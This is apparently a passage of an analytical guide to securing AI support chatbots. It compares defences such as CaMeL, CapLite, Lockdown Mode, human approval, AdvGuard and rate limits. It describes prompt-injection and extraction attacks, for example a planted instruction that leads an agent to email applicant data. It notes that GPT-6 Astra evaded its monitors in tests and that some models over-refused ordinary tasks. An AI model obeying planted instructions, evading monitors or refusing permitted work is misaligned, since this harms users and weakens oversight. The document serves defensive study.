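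CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended assistant. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models wrote about 35 times as much text as without the defence, at a total cost of $5.40. That is affordable for an office assistant, but a shop with thousands of short chats a day might find the expense hard to justify.

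### Repairs and alternatives from 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that linking several protected agents creates a vulnerability. In their demonstration, one agent fetched information about job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction, and another sent a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent safely handled the summary as data, but then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

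The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and the task completion rate fell by only about three more percentage points. But the interpreter inherits a known flaw from CaMeL. If untrusted text determines which part of a program runs, a value set in that part can keep its trusted label.

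CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the model's program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and uses a standard verification tool to test rules against all of them. A company could require, for instance, that no path sends a reset link before an ownership check. If a path breaks the rule, the tool returns that path and the model tries to repair the program. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the program reached the forbidden step, perhaps after several other actions. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

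Xu and colleagues took security decisions away from the model entirely. They first tested other defences in which the model writes its own rules for what to allow. With one of these, Progent, attacks succeeded against 14 of the 15 models, and in two model families, the larger models did worse. In their own system, CapLite, the model lists the changes it intends to make before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then allows a change only if the user's request states exactly whom or what it affects, such as the recipient or the amount.

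None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, which used fewer tokens than an undefended assistant but completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks. CapLite also doesn't control the wording of messages, so an outsider could still influence what the assistant writes to the intended recipient.

CaMeL and CapLite both rely on the user being honest. This makes sense for a personal assistant but not for a public support chat, where the user may be the attacker. CapLite would have accepted the Instagram hackers' email address because it appeared in the user's request, as its rule requires. A support chatbot therefore needs the checks on identity and permission first. CaMeL and CapLite are useful additions if the chatbot also reads reviews, emails or documents.

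### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A company can also keep the model's planning as it is and close the routes by which data might leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends this optional setting for people who handle sensitive information.

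In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of contacting the live sites. The setting turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and it restricts the display of images, which both EchoLeak and ChatGPhish used. On personal accounts, it also blocks live connections to outside services. In company-managed workspaces, an administrator decides which apps to allow. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, advises administrators not to allow actions that write data where an attacker might see it. For example, an assistant that can edit a shared document can leak data through it without sending a message.

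Willison (2026) approves of the design because it is enforced by fixed rules rather than by a model that an attacker could persuade. He also infers from the setting's existence that, without it, ChatGPT doesn't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. Fixed rules can still have gaps. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported one such flaw, involving web page previews, which OpenAI has patched.

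The setting doesn't stop prompt injection itself. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, so a user who asks for a supplier's bank details might get the attacker's instead.

### Does a better model fix the problem?

Stack Overflow's essay argues that a more capable model "would have handed over the same accounts with better grammar". This seems right for most of the stolen Instagram accounts, because little in the request distinguished an impostor from a locked-out owner. A better model might have flagged a stranger's request for the Obama White House's account, but most of the roughly 20,000 accounts belonged to people it had no information about.

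The claim is much weaker for instructions planted in outside text, because in that case there is something for the model to detect. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent of the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. Moving from the oldest of these models to the newest would have greatly reduced the number of successful attacks.

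The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's zero may mean the benchmark's attacks are too easy to resist, and that more adaptable attackers in a large contest had some success against every leading model included. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test, so its low figure may partly reflect a general reluctance to act. More capable models also aren't always safer. Among the mostly small models that Xu and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded more often against the stronger ones.

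A better model can reduce the number of successful attacks, but it can't replace a check on who is asking. Better models also make the stricter designs more practical, since the strongest models had the fewest tasks they could no longer complete under CaMeL.

### Permitted actions with a bad purpose

Access control would have stopped the Instagram resets requested by people who had no right to them. It can't stop an authorized user from making a permitted request for a bad purpose. For example, an employee with access to customer records may ask an assistant for a complete list because he is about to join a competitor. The permission check will succeed, just as it would if he needed the list for his job.

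An attacker can also trick an account's owner into making a change for him. A caller pretending to be from the shop's security team might persuade Elena to change her recovery email to a "safe" address he gives her. She signs in, enters the code from her phone and approves the change. If the caller reads her the confirmation code sent to the new address, she passes that check too. The notice sent to her old address doesn't help, because she already knows about the change.

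## Human review and its limits

The shop could have an employee review Elena's request before changing the address. The employee might wonder why a customer of ten years wants a new mailbox, phone her, and learn about the caller from the "security team". The automatic checks cover Elena's identity and permissions, but an employee can also ask why she wants the change. How much this helps depends on when the employee reviews the request, what they can see, and how many other requests they have already reviewed that day.

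### Where a person can step in

| Arrangement | What it can catch | How late |
|---|---|---|
| The user confirms the action | A misunderstanding, or an action caused by planted text | Before anything happens |
| An employee approves the action | A request that is odd for this customer | Before anything happens, but the customer has to wait |
| Difficult cases go to an employee | Only what the chatbot or a rule recognises as difficult | Before anything happens, in those cases |
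| An employee checks a sample afterwards | A fault that keeps recurring | Days or weeks after the first harm |

Asking the user to confirm an action takes little effort, but it protects the account owner only if the owner is the person in the chat. In the ServiceNow attack, the confirmation question went to the impostor.

If a chatbot hands only difficult cases to employees, it may miss a successful attack because the request looks easy. Instagram's assistant completed the hackers' requests without trouble, so nothing prompted it to pass them on. A fixed rule, such as sending every refund above $200 to an employee, doesn't depend on the chatbot detecting a problem.

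Checking a sample can shorten an attack that lasts for weeks, although it can't save the first victim. If Meta employees had checked one in every hundred password resets through its tool, their sample would have included about 200 of the roughly 20,000 accounts Meta later counted. That count is an upper bound, but even a tenth as many thefts would have put about 20 in the sample. To recognize a theft, the employees would have needed to see both the registered email address and the one that received the reset link.

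### The check nobody wrote down

Stack Overflow's essay assumes that a support worker would have stopped the Instagram thefts. That is true only if support workers once handled such requests and would probably have noticed that these were odd and refused them without a rule telling them to.

Instagram's users had complained for years that they couldn't get help from staff, so the company may have had few support workers left for a chatbot to replace. The argument applies much better to a bank or a small shop.

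A worker would have been more likely to sense something odd with a famous account than with an ordinary one. In the essay's example, a stranger redirects a celebrity's recovery email, which would make most people pause. For an ordinary account, the worker would see an unfamiliar name and a new address, as in many honest requests.

Criminals also talk human help desks into resetting passwords. The best-known recent example comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk. The following account is Clorox's, and Cognizant disputes it.

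According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that a criminal called the help desk run by its contractor Cognizant several times on August 11, 2023. Staff allegedly reset an employee's passwords and multi-factor authentication without ever verifying the caller's identity, which Clorox says its procedures required. The complaint, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), says Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". Clorox says staff also failed to send the emails that should have alerted the employee and their manager, and it puts its losses at $380 million.

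Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

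If the allegations are true, the staff skipped a check that Clorox had put in writing. Employees can use their judgment to refuse a request even when the rules allow it, but they can also ignore the rules and grant one that is forbidden.

In 2019, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested five American prepaid phone carriers for *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*. Research assistants called each carrier ten times and asked to move a number, from an account the researchers controlled, to a new SIM card. Whoever holds that card receives the owner's calls and text messages, including login codes. All 30 calls to Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile succeeded, according to Urgent Communications' *New SIM-swap hacks highlight carriers’ wobbly security*. At the other two carriers, the callers could not pass any of the identity checks, but staff made the change anyway in nine of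 20 calls.

In total, 39 of the 50 attempts succeeded. In the nine cases, the carriers' software had let staff change the account without completing a check. The 11 failures aren't evidence that staff became suspicious either, because those callers had also failed the formal checks. The carriers may have tightened their procedures since 2019, and T-Mobile told the researchers it had dropped one of the weak ones.

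Stack Overflow's essay is probably right that chatbots sometimes remove a human check, but these cases give little reason to think the check was strong. Human review is more useful as an addition to software checks, where an employee can refuse requests the software would allow but can't override its refusals.

### How people treat approval requests

Three studies from 2026 put harmful or unrequested actions in front of people and counted how many they approved.

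The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming assistant that can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an office assistant. Half of the requests were unsafe, and some groups of volunteers saw more information than others.

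*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Study and type of request | People | Harmful or unrequested actions approved |
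|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one dangerous command | 1,053 | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full history in time order | 20 | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect spelled out | 20 | 24% |
| Yan, approval for every action | 34 | 40% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers who are. Anthropic also sells an alternative to human review, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

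Some of the approvals in Yan's study were arguably sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 12 let it read their recent bank transactions. But participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

People also become less careful as they review more requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they do seem willing to object when the question is substantial.

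For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved them by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in surveys, so they may be less careful than they reported.

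*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The paper covers only reported problems, so these figures don't show how often review works.

Fatigue is a smaller worry in customer support than in programming, because a customer who changes her recovery address once in five years has not had 50 similar requests that morning. Yet Yan's participants, the closest match to her, approved many unrequested actions even though they had little time to get tired. Fatigue is a greater worry with routine payments, where people often stop responding to repeated warnings, according to *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*.

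An employee who approves requests all day is more like the programmers, because reviewing is the job rather than an interruption to it, and the company can train the employee and measure the results. But nearly all the requests will be honest, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 percent. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so a real support team might well do worse than their volunteers.

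A company can counter this by mixing known test cases into the queue, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Extra test cases with feedback helped the students spot the rare real ones. Later experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the test cases resembled the real targets. A team trained this way to review support requests would probably also improve most at spotting the kinds of fraud in its tests, although reading a request differs from searching a picture.

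Review fails when the interface does not show the reviewer what the system will act on. In Hossain and colleagues' study, most of the improvement came from showing people the exact details of the action, the full history and the user's original restriction. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, though the study was too small to be sure. Decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds when the effect was spelled out, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86 percent compared with 92.

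### How many reviewers a company would need

The number of reviewers is

requests per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day.

Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day to look something up or change something. Two percent of them, or 200, are for actions that the shop can't undo. A review takes three minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews. These numbers are invented.

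| What employees review | Requests per day | Minutes each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 3 | 84 |
| Irreversible actions | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Irreversible actions, more thoroughly | 200 | 10 | 6 |

A real shop would need more people to cover nights, holidays and busy periods. Reviewing everything would cost so much that there would be little point in having the chatbot.

A manager might try to save money by cutting reviews to 16 seconds each, so that eight people could handle all 10,000 requests. But at that speed, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests when using the ordinary prompt.

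Reviewing fewer requests also means that each employee sees fraud more often. If one fraudulent request for an irreversible action arrives each day, each of the 84 reviewers would see one about every 84 working days. Each of the six would see one about every six working days and would have ten minutes to review it.

### Which actions merit review

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, a 2026 catalogue, sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Stack Overflow's essay lists payments, deletions, permission changes and account recovery as actions that need a person's approval or a firm rule.

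It isn't always obvious which actions are irreversible. The shop can quickly restore Elena's old recovery address, but a thief who read her messages in the meantime still knows what they said. An order lookup changes nothing in the database, but if it reveals a home address to the wrong person, the shop can't undo the disclosure. Lookups are far too common for employees to review, so software has to control them.

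Companies can also make some actions reversible. A shop could hold a refund for a day before paying it, or keep deleted records for a month. This is often cheaper than reviewing each request. Salerno and colleagues suggest telling users in each permission request whether they can undo the action, and asking for extra confirmation only when the action is hard to reverse.

Human review is most useful when the employee has evidence that the chatbot lacks. An employee who reads only the conversation has no more to go on than the chatbot did. Access to earlier refund claims, or a call to the customer on the number already on file, lets the employee check the customer's story. A manager may also know that the person asking for the complete customer list has just resigned.

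### Account owners who could not reach anyone

MacRumors (2026) reports that some people who had lost their Instagram accounts could not recover them through the AI assistant and had no option to speak with a human, a complaint that 404 Media also heard. An automated recovery system will sometimes turn away a real owner, and that mistake may be permanent if the owner cannot appeal to a person.

A telephone line would help these users, but impostors would call it too. The phone carriers' staff handed over numbers to callers who had failed every check. The company could let employees freeze an account for any plausible caller but require proper proof before giving anyone access to it. A prankster could then lock a stranger's account for a day or two, but that is much easier to repair than a theft.

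## Abuse detection, filters and trained resistance

Abuse detection is automatic monitoring of messages, sessions and actions for signs of attack. It helps support staff find accounts they may need to freeze, since employees can't read every conversation. Because it runs on every chat, even a small error rate affects many honest customers.

### Where a defence can look

| What the software examines | What usually runs there | What it tends to miss |
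|---|---|---|
| One message | An input classifier | An attack spread over several harmless-looking messages |
| A series of messages from one user | A comparison of the messages, or a rate limit | An attacker with several accounts |
| The reply | A search for the prompt's wording or a marker string | A translated or paraphrased leak |
| The tool call | Fixed rules, or a second model that judges the action | A permitted action with a bad purpose |
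| The account across sessions | A review of its history, which may end in a ban | An offender who opens a new account |

An input classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary messages. It scores each new message, and the software blocks those that score above a threshold the deployer chooses. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more ordinary messages from customers. A classifier can also scan emails and retrieved documents, though the EchoLeak researchers got past a filter of this kind.

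A marker string is a long random string that the deployer adds to the system prompt solely to detect leaks. Ordinary replies should not contain it, so if it appears in one, the prompt has almost certainly leaked, and the software can block the reply and alert someone. False alarms should be very rare, but the marker catches only replies that copy that part of the prompt word for word. A deployer can also put a marker in its data, for example as an invented customer record that nobody should need to open.

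A rule in ordinary software or another model can check a tool call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, says the company monitors all of the model's tool use for signs that it is acting against its users' or developers' intentions. This takes significant computing power. Such a monitor might also detect the effects of a planted instruction. But in tests, the model sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to, and an attacker could in principle plant an instruction to do the same.

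### How well current models resist

Providers train their models to resist injection because a model that ignores a planted instruction leaves nothing for the other checks to catch. They publish the results in system cards, and these results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Model and date | Test | How the test counts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own, direct | Per query | 0.01% |
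| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own, indirect | Per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's, indirect | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's own, direct | Per query | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's own, indirect | Per query | 2.87% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

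The GPT-6 Sol figures come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The Claude figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that analysed Anthropic's system card.

Direct injection now almost never works in OpenAI's own tests. Indirect injection is more of a problem, and the risk varies by model. By these figures, a planted instruction was about 14 times as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra.

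Gray Swan, an outside company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, tried 1,810 attacks from its contests on GPT-6 Astra. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, about two-thirds lower than the 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own indirect test, the success rate fell proportionally much more, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. The two tests count differently, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in its own tests, so Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

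Claude Fable 5's 0.41 percent is a clear improvement on Claude Opus 4.8's 2.09 percent. Its meaning for a deployer is less clear, because the figure could be measured per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41 percent of single attempts worked and the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in 56 percent of scenarios. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the result is excellent. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, a closely related model, had the best result up to June on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

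Google does not seem to have published a comparable injection figure for its Gemini 4 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7 percent chance of yielding to a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons, compared with 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are weak evidence of whether Gemini would obey an instruction planted in a customer's email. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Carbon has done well on the others, but PromptArmor has an interest in making its own test look hard.

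An attack's success can depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded on the first attempt 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1 percent with them.

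If those attempts had been independent, a 17.8 percent success rate per attempt would have given a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The figure was only 78.6 percent after 200, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and that attacks on others almost never succeeded. A deployer therefore can't take one percentage from a system card and apply it to a shop's chatbot, which has its own tools and sources of outside text.

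A new version of a model is not always better than the last. In November, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted the new model's refusals for high-risk requests after noticing that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly fixed the problem. Deployers should repeat their own tests when they upgrade, because a rented model can get weaker in one respect while improving in others.

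### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a filter on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attacks adapted to each defence, and found that the defences did far worse than in their original tests.

The attacker has an advantage because the defender must choose a defence first. A filter may recognise 99 percent of last year's attacks in a fixed test, but the attacker needs only one new wording that it doesn't recognise. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of protection against someone prepared to spend a week on the problem. Filters are still useful because stopping casual attempts leaves fewer conversations to investigate.

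No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared in 2026. Instead, researchers and providers have made their tests harder. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government bodies that test AI. The competition is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks because contestants can adapt after each failure.

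OpenAI now tests jailbreaks with automated attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also kept some of the attackers out of training so that the test would include unfamiliar ones. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker kept out of training. These changes answer part of the criticism, but OpenAI chose both sets of attackers, and a criminal may try something that neither set would.

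### AdvGuard

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector designed to stop prompt extraction. AdvGuard looks for the similar messages an attacker sends when repeatedly rewording a request. The paper assumes the attacker can send any number of messages in one session, hide extraction attempts among harmless questions and learn from every reply or refusal, but can't see the system prompt or the inside of the model.

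AdvGuard sits in front of the model and receives only the user's messages and which session they belong to. Because it has no access to the replies or the system prompt, it can detect behaviour that looks like extraction but not whether anything has leaked. It works in three stages.

1. A classifier scores each message by itself and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. The software converts each remaining message to a list of numbers, its embedding, and links it to the most similar earlier message if the two are similar enough. The links gradually join related messages into groups, and each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A statistical test then picks out groups with unusually high scores.
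3. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups. A customer who edits a letter over many messages also produces a large group, and the network has learned from examples to distinguish this from an attack. If it classifies a group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers mixed messages from four known attack methods with ordinary ones, at a ratio of one to nine. They compared AdvGuard with two filters that judge each message separately, Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI's LLM Guard.

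| Attack method | AdvGuard | PromptGuard 2 | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 91–100% | 95–97% | 92–96% |
| PromptFuzz | 93–100% | 91–95% | 93–95% |
| LeakAgent | 94–100% | 35% | 71–72% |
| PLeak | 94–99% | 57% | 77–78% |

*Share of hostile messages detected, across five sets of ordinary messages, from Nayan and colleagues.*

AdvGuard wrongly flagged 0 to 3.4 percent of ordinary messages, in most cases fewer than the other two did. When the researchers hid the attacks in ordinary conversations, AdvGuard detected all of them and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 3.4 percent of the harmless messages.

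The filters that judge single messages did well against the first two methods but badly against LeakAgent and PLeak, which search automatically for queries that work. This supports judging messages as a series. However, the comparison may overstate AdvGuard's advantage, because the researchers did not tune the other two filters, and both are meant for a wider range of attacks.

AdvGuard was also tested between the PLeak and LeakAgent attackers and four small open models. The attackers recovered 73 to 95 percent of the prompts exactly without a defence, and at most 1 percent with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper, an older defence, did about as well. It estimates whether a reply depends on the hidden prompt and, if so, has the model answer again with a dummy prompt. Unlike PromptKeeper, AdvGuard needs no access to the replies, so a deployer can add it to almost any rented model. It delays each message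 by an average of 33 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice.

Both attackers adjust to the replies they get, but the researchers ran them with default settings, so neither was set up to keep its messages dissimilar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a problem with older detectors of repeated attacks on classifiers that applies here too. A detector that relies only on similarity needs a strict definition of "similar" to avoid false alarms, but a strict definition is easier for an adaptive attacker to evade. AdvGuard's third stage is meant to avoid this tradeoff by letting the second stage use a looser definition.

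The second and third stages start only when a group contains 30 related messages. Average length ranged from about 4 to 12 turns in the ordinary conversations the researchers used. A visitor who extracts the prompt in ten messages is therefore checked only by the first classifier. On its own, that classifier detected at least 95 percent of hostile messages in one set of tests but only 69 percent in the tests with conversations. In the latter, it also flagged up to 18 percent of harmless messages.

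Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who divide their messages among several accounts or sessions, instructions that arrive through documents or tools, and jailbreaks and other kinds of misuse. AdvGuard would therefore not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the employee asked an ordinary question, or the Instagram thefts, in which the attackers weren't trying to obtain the prompt. The researchers rightly argue that using several identities makes an attack slower and more expensive, but opening a new session on a public website may take only a few seconds.

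### A million chats with a hundred attackers

The tests of AdvGuard used one hostile message for every nine ordinary ones. Attacks are likely to be far rarer on a real website, so a larger share of alerts would be false alarms.

Suppose a company's chatbot has a million chats, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95 percent of the hostile chats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. In general, if *b* is the share of chats that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

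*d b* / (*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

If an employee spends three minutes on each alert, finding 95 attacks will take about 505 hours, or more than five hours for each. The employee will also see about a hundred false alarms for every real attack, and people start to overlook real attacks when false alarms are that common.

A better detection rate hardly helps, because catching all 100 attacks would add only five true alerts and remove no false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alerts would then be real. Requiring two detectors to agree would achieve this if their mistakes were independent, since 1 percent of 1 percent is 0.01 percent. In practice their mistakes would overlap. For example, a customer who pastes in a suspicious email to ask whether the shop sent it would probably set off both.

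The same arithmetic applies to AdvGuard. In its test with all four attack methods and the most varied set of ordinary conversations, it detected 98 percent of hostile messages and wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of the rest. With one hostile message in ten, about 76 percent of its alerts were correct. If one in 10,000 were hostile, the same rates would produce 98 correct alerts and about 34,000 false ones per million messages, so only about 0.3 percent of alerts would be correct.

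These calculations assume that attacks are rare and arrive steadily. When a trick spreads on social media, as it did at Watsonville, hostile chats may briefly outnumber ordinary ones. A simple alert for unusual traffic, like Fullpath's, is then enough to reveal the attack.

### Counting privileged actions

False alarms are a smaller problem when a company monitors actions instead of conversations. Most chats never lead to a password reset, a change of recovery address or a new administrator account. Monitoring only these actions leaves far fewer events to examine, and attacks make up a larger share of them.

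The Instagram thefts are the best example. Meta's upper bound of 20,225 accounts averages about 450 a day over the 45 days before it discovered the breach. The method was spreading on Telegram by late May, so the daily number may have been much lower in April and much higher at the end.

Suppose the tool sent 10,000 reset links a day (an invented figure) and 450 went to thieves. The detector from the previous example, with the same error rates, would produce about 428 true alerts and 96 false ones. About 82 percent of the alerts would be real, compared with less than 1 percent for the chats.

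The busier the tool was, the harder it would have been to notice the thefts in a simple daily total. An extra 450 links would have almost doubled the total if the tool normally sent 500 a day, but could pass for ordinary variation if it normally sent 10,000.

Counting the links sent to unregistered addresses would have been much more revealing. That count should have been zero, so a single such link would have shown that the address check wasn't working. The true number may have been higher than 20,225, because Meta left out accounts that two-factor authentication had protected. A monitor that reused the tool's faulty comparison would probably also have reported zero, so it would have had to compare the record of outgoing mail with the registered addresses independently.

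In its notices to the states, Meta did not disclose how many links the tool sent in total, how the thefts were spread over the 45 days, whether any alarm monitored the tool, or what led to the discovery on May 31. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta lacked a count like this, had one that failed, or had one that nobody looked at.

Similar counts would expose other attacks. An attack like Zenity's on Salesforce could change hundreds of customers' email addresses to the same one in an afternoon, which is very unusual. An agent that normally opens one customer's record per enquiry should set off an alarm when it opens a thousand.

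Counting actions doesn't protect the first victim, and it may never detect a thief who wants only one account. It also requires records that some deployers don't have. Several of the website plugins, for example, didn't log forged messages or retrieved text. To be useful, the alarm should stop the action automatically or reach someone who can switch the tool off. At the average rate of the Instagram thefts, about 3,000 accounts would have been stolen before an alert appeared in a weekly report.

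### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit caps how many messages one user can send or actions they can take in a given time. It works against attacks that need many tries. In the earlier example of prompt extraction, each try had a 1 percent chance of success, so 100 tries gave the attacker a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of ten tries a day would reduce that to about 10 percent on the first day. But the attacker could get back to 63 percent by returning for ten days or using ten accounts.

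Limits on actions are harder to get round than limits on messages, because the company can tie them to the account under attack. If the shop allows one change of recovery address per account per week, an attacker can't make more changes to that account by using more identities. A limit on messages can apply only to whatever identifies the sender. On a public website, this may be just a cookie, which visitors can delete, or a network address, which an entire office may share.

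OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts behind the fraud operations they found. A provider can also restrict a user without closing the account. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. This does less damage than a ban if the flag is wrong.

Provider bans work poorly against attacks on a shop's chatbot. All the shop's visitors reach the model through the shop's access key, so the provider may see a single customer sending both good and bad messages. Banning that customer would shut down the chatbot for everyone. The shop has to find and block the abusive visitor itself, or pass the provider an identifier for each visitor so the provider can help.

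Providers also search their records after someone reports a problem. When a researcher claimed to have got dangerous material from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and found that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic then reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. A search like this can correct a false report or reveal other victims, but the company conducting it has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat it.

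### Blocked customers and stored conversations

If the detector in the earlier example blocked chats automatically, it would turn away 9,999 honest customers to stop 95 attackers. That might be worse for a shop than a few leaked prompts, most of which contain nothing secret, but it might be acceptable for a bank whose chatbot can move money.

False alarms are unlikely to affect all customers equally. A customer whose question the chatbot has misunderstood will often rephrase it four or five times, and detectors like AdvGuard look for repeated rephrasing. AdvGuard's last stage is meant partly to protect such customers, and in one set of conversations it reduced false alarms from 6.7 percent to 3.2 percent. All the test messages were in English, so the rate could be quite different for customers who write in other languages.

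Training a model to resist abuse can also make it refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests of its coding assistant much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

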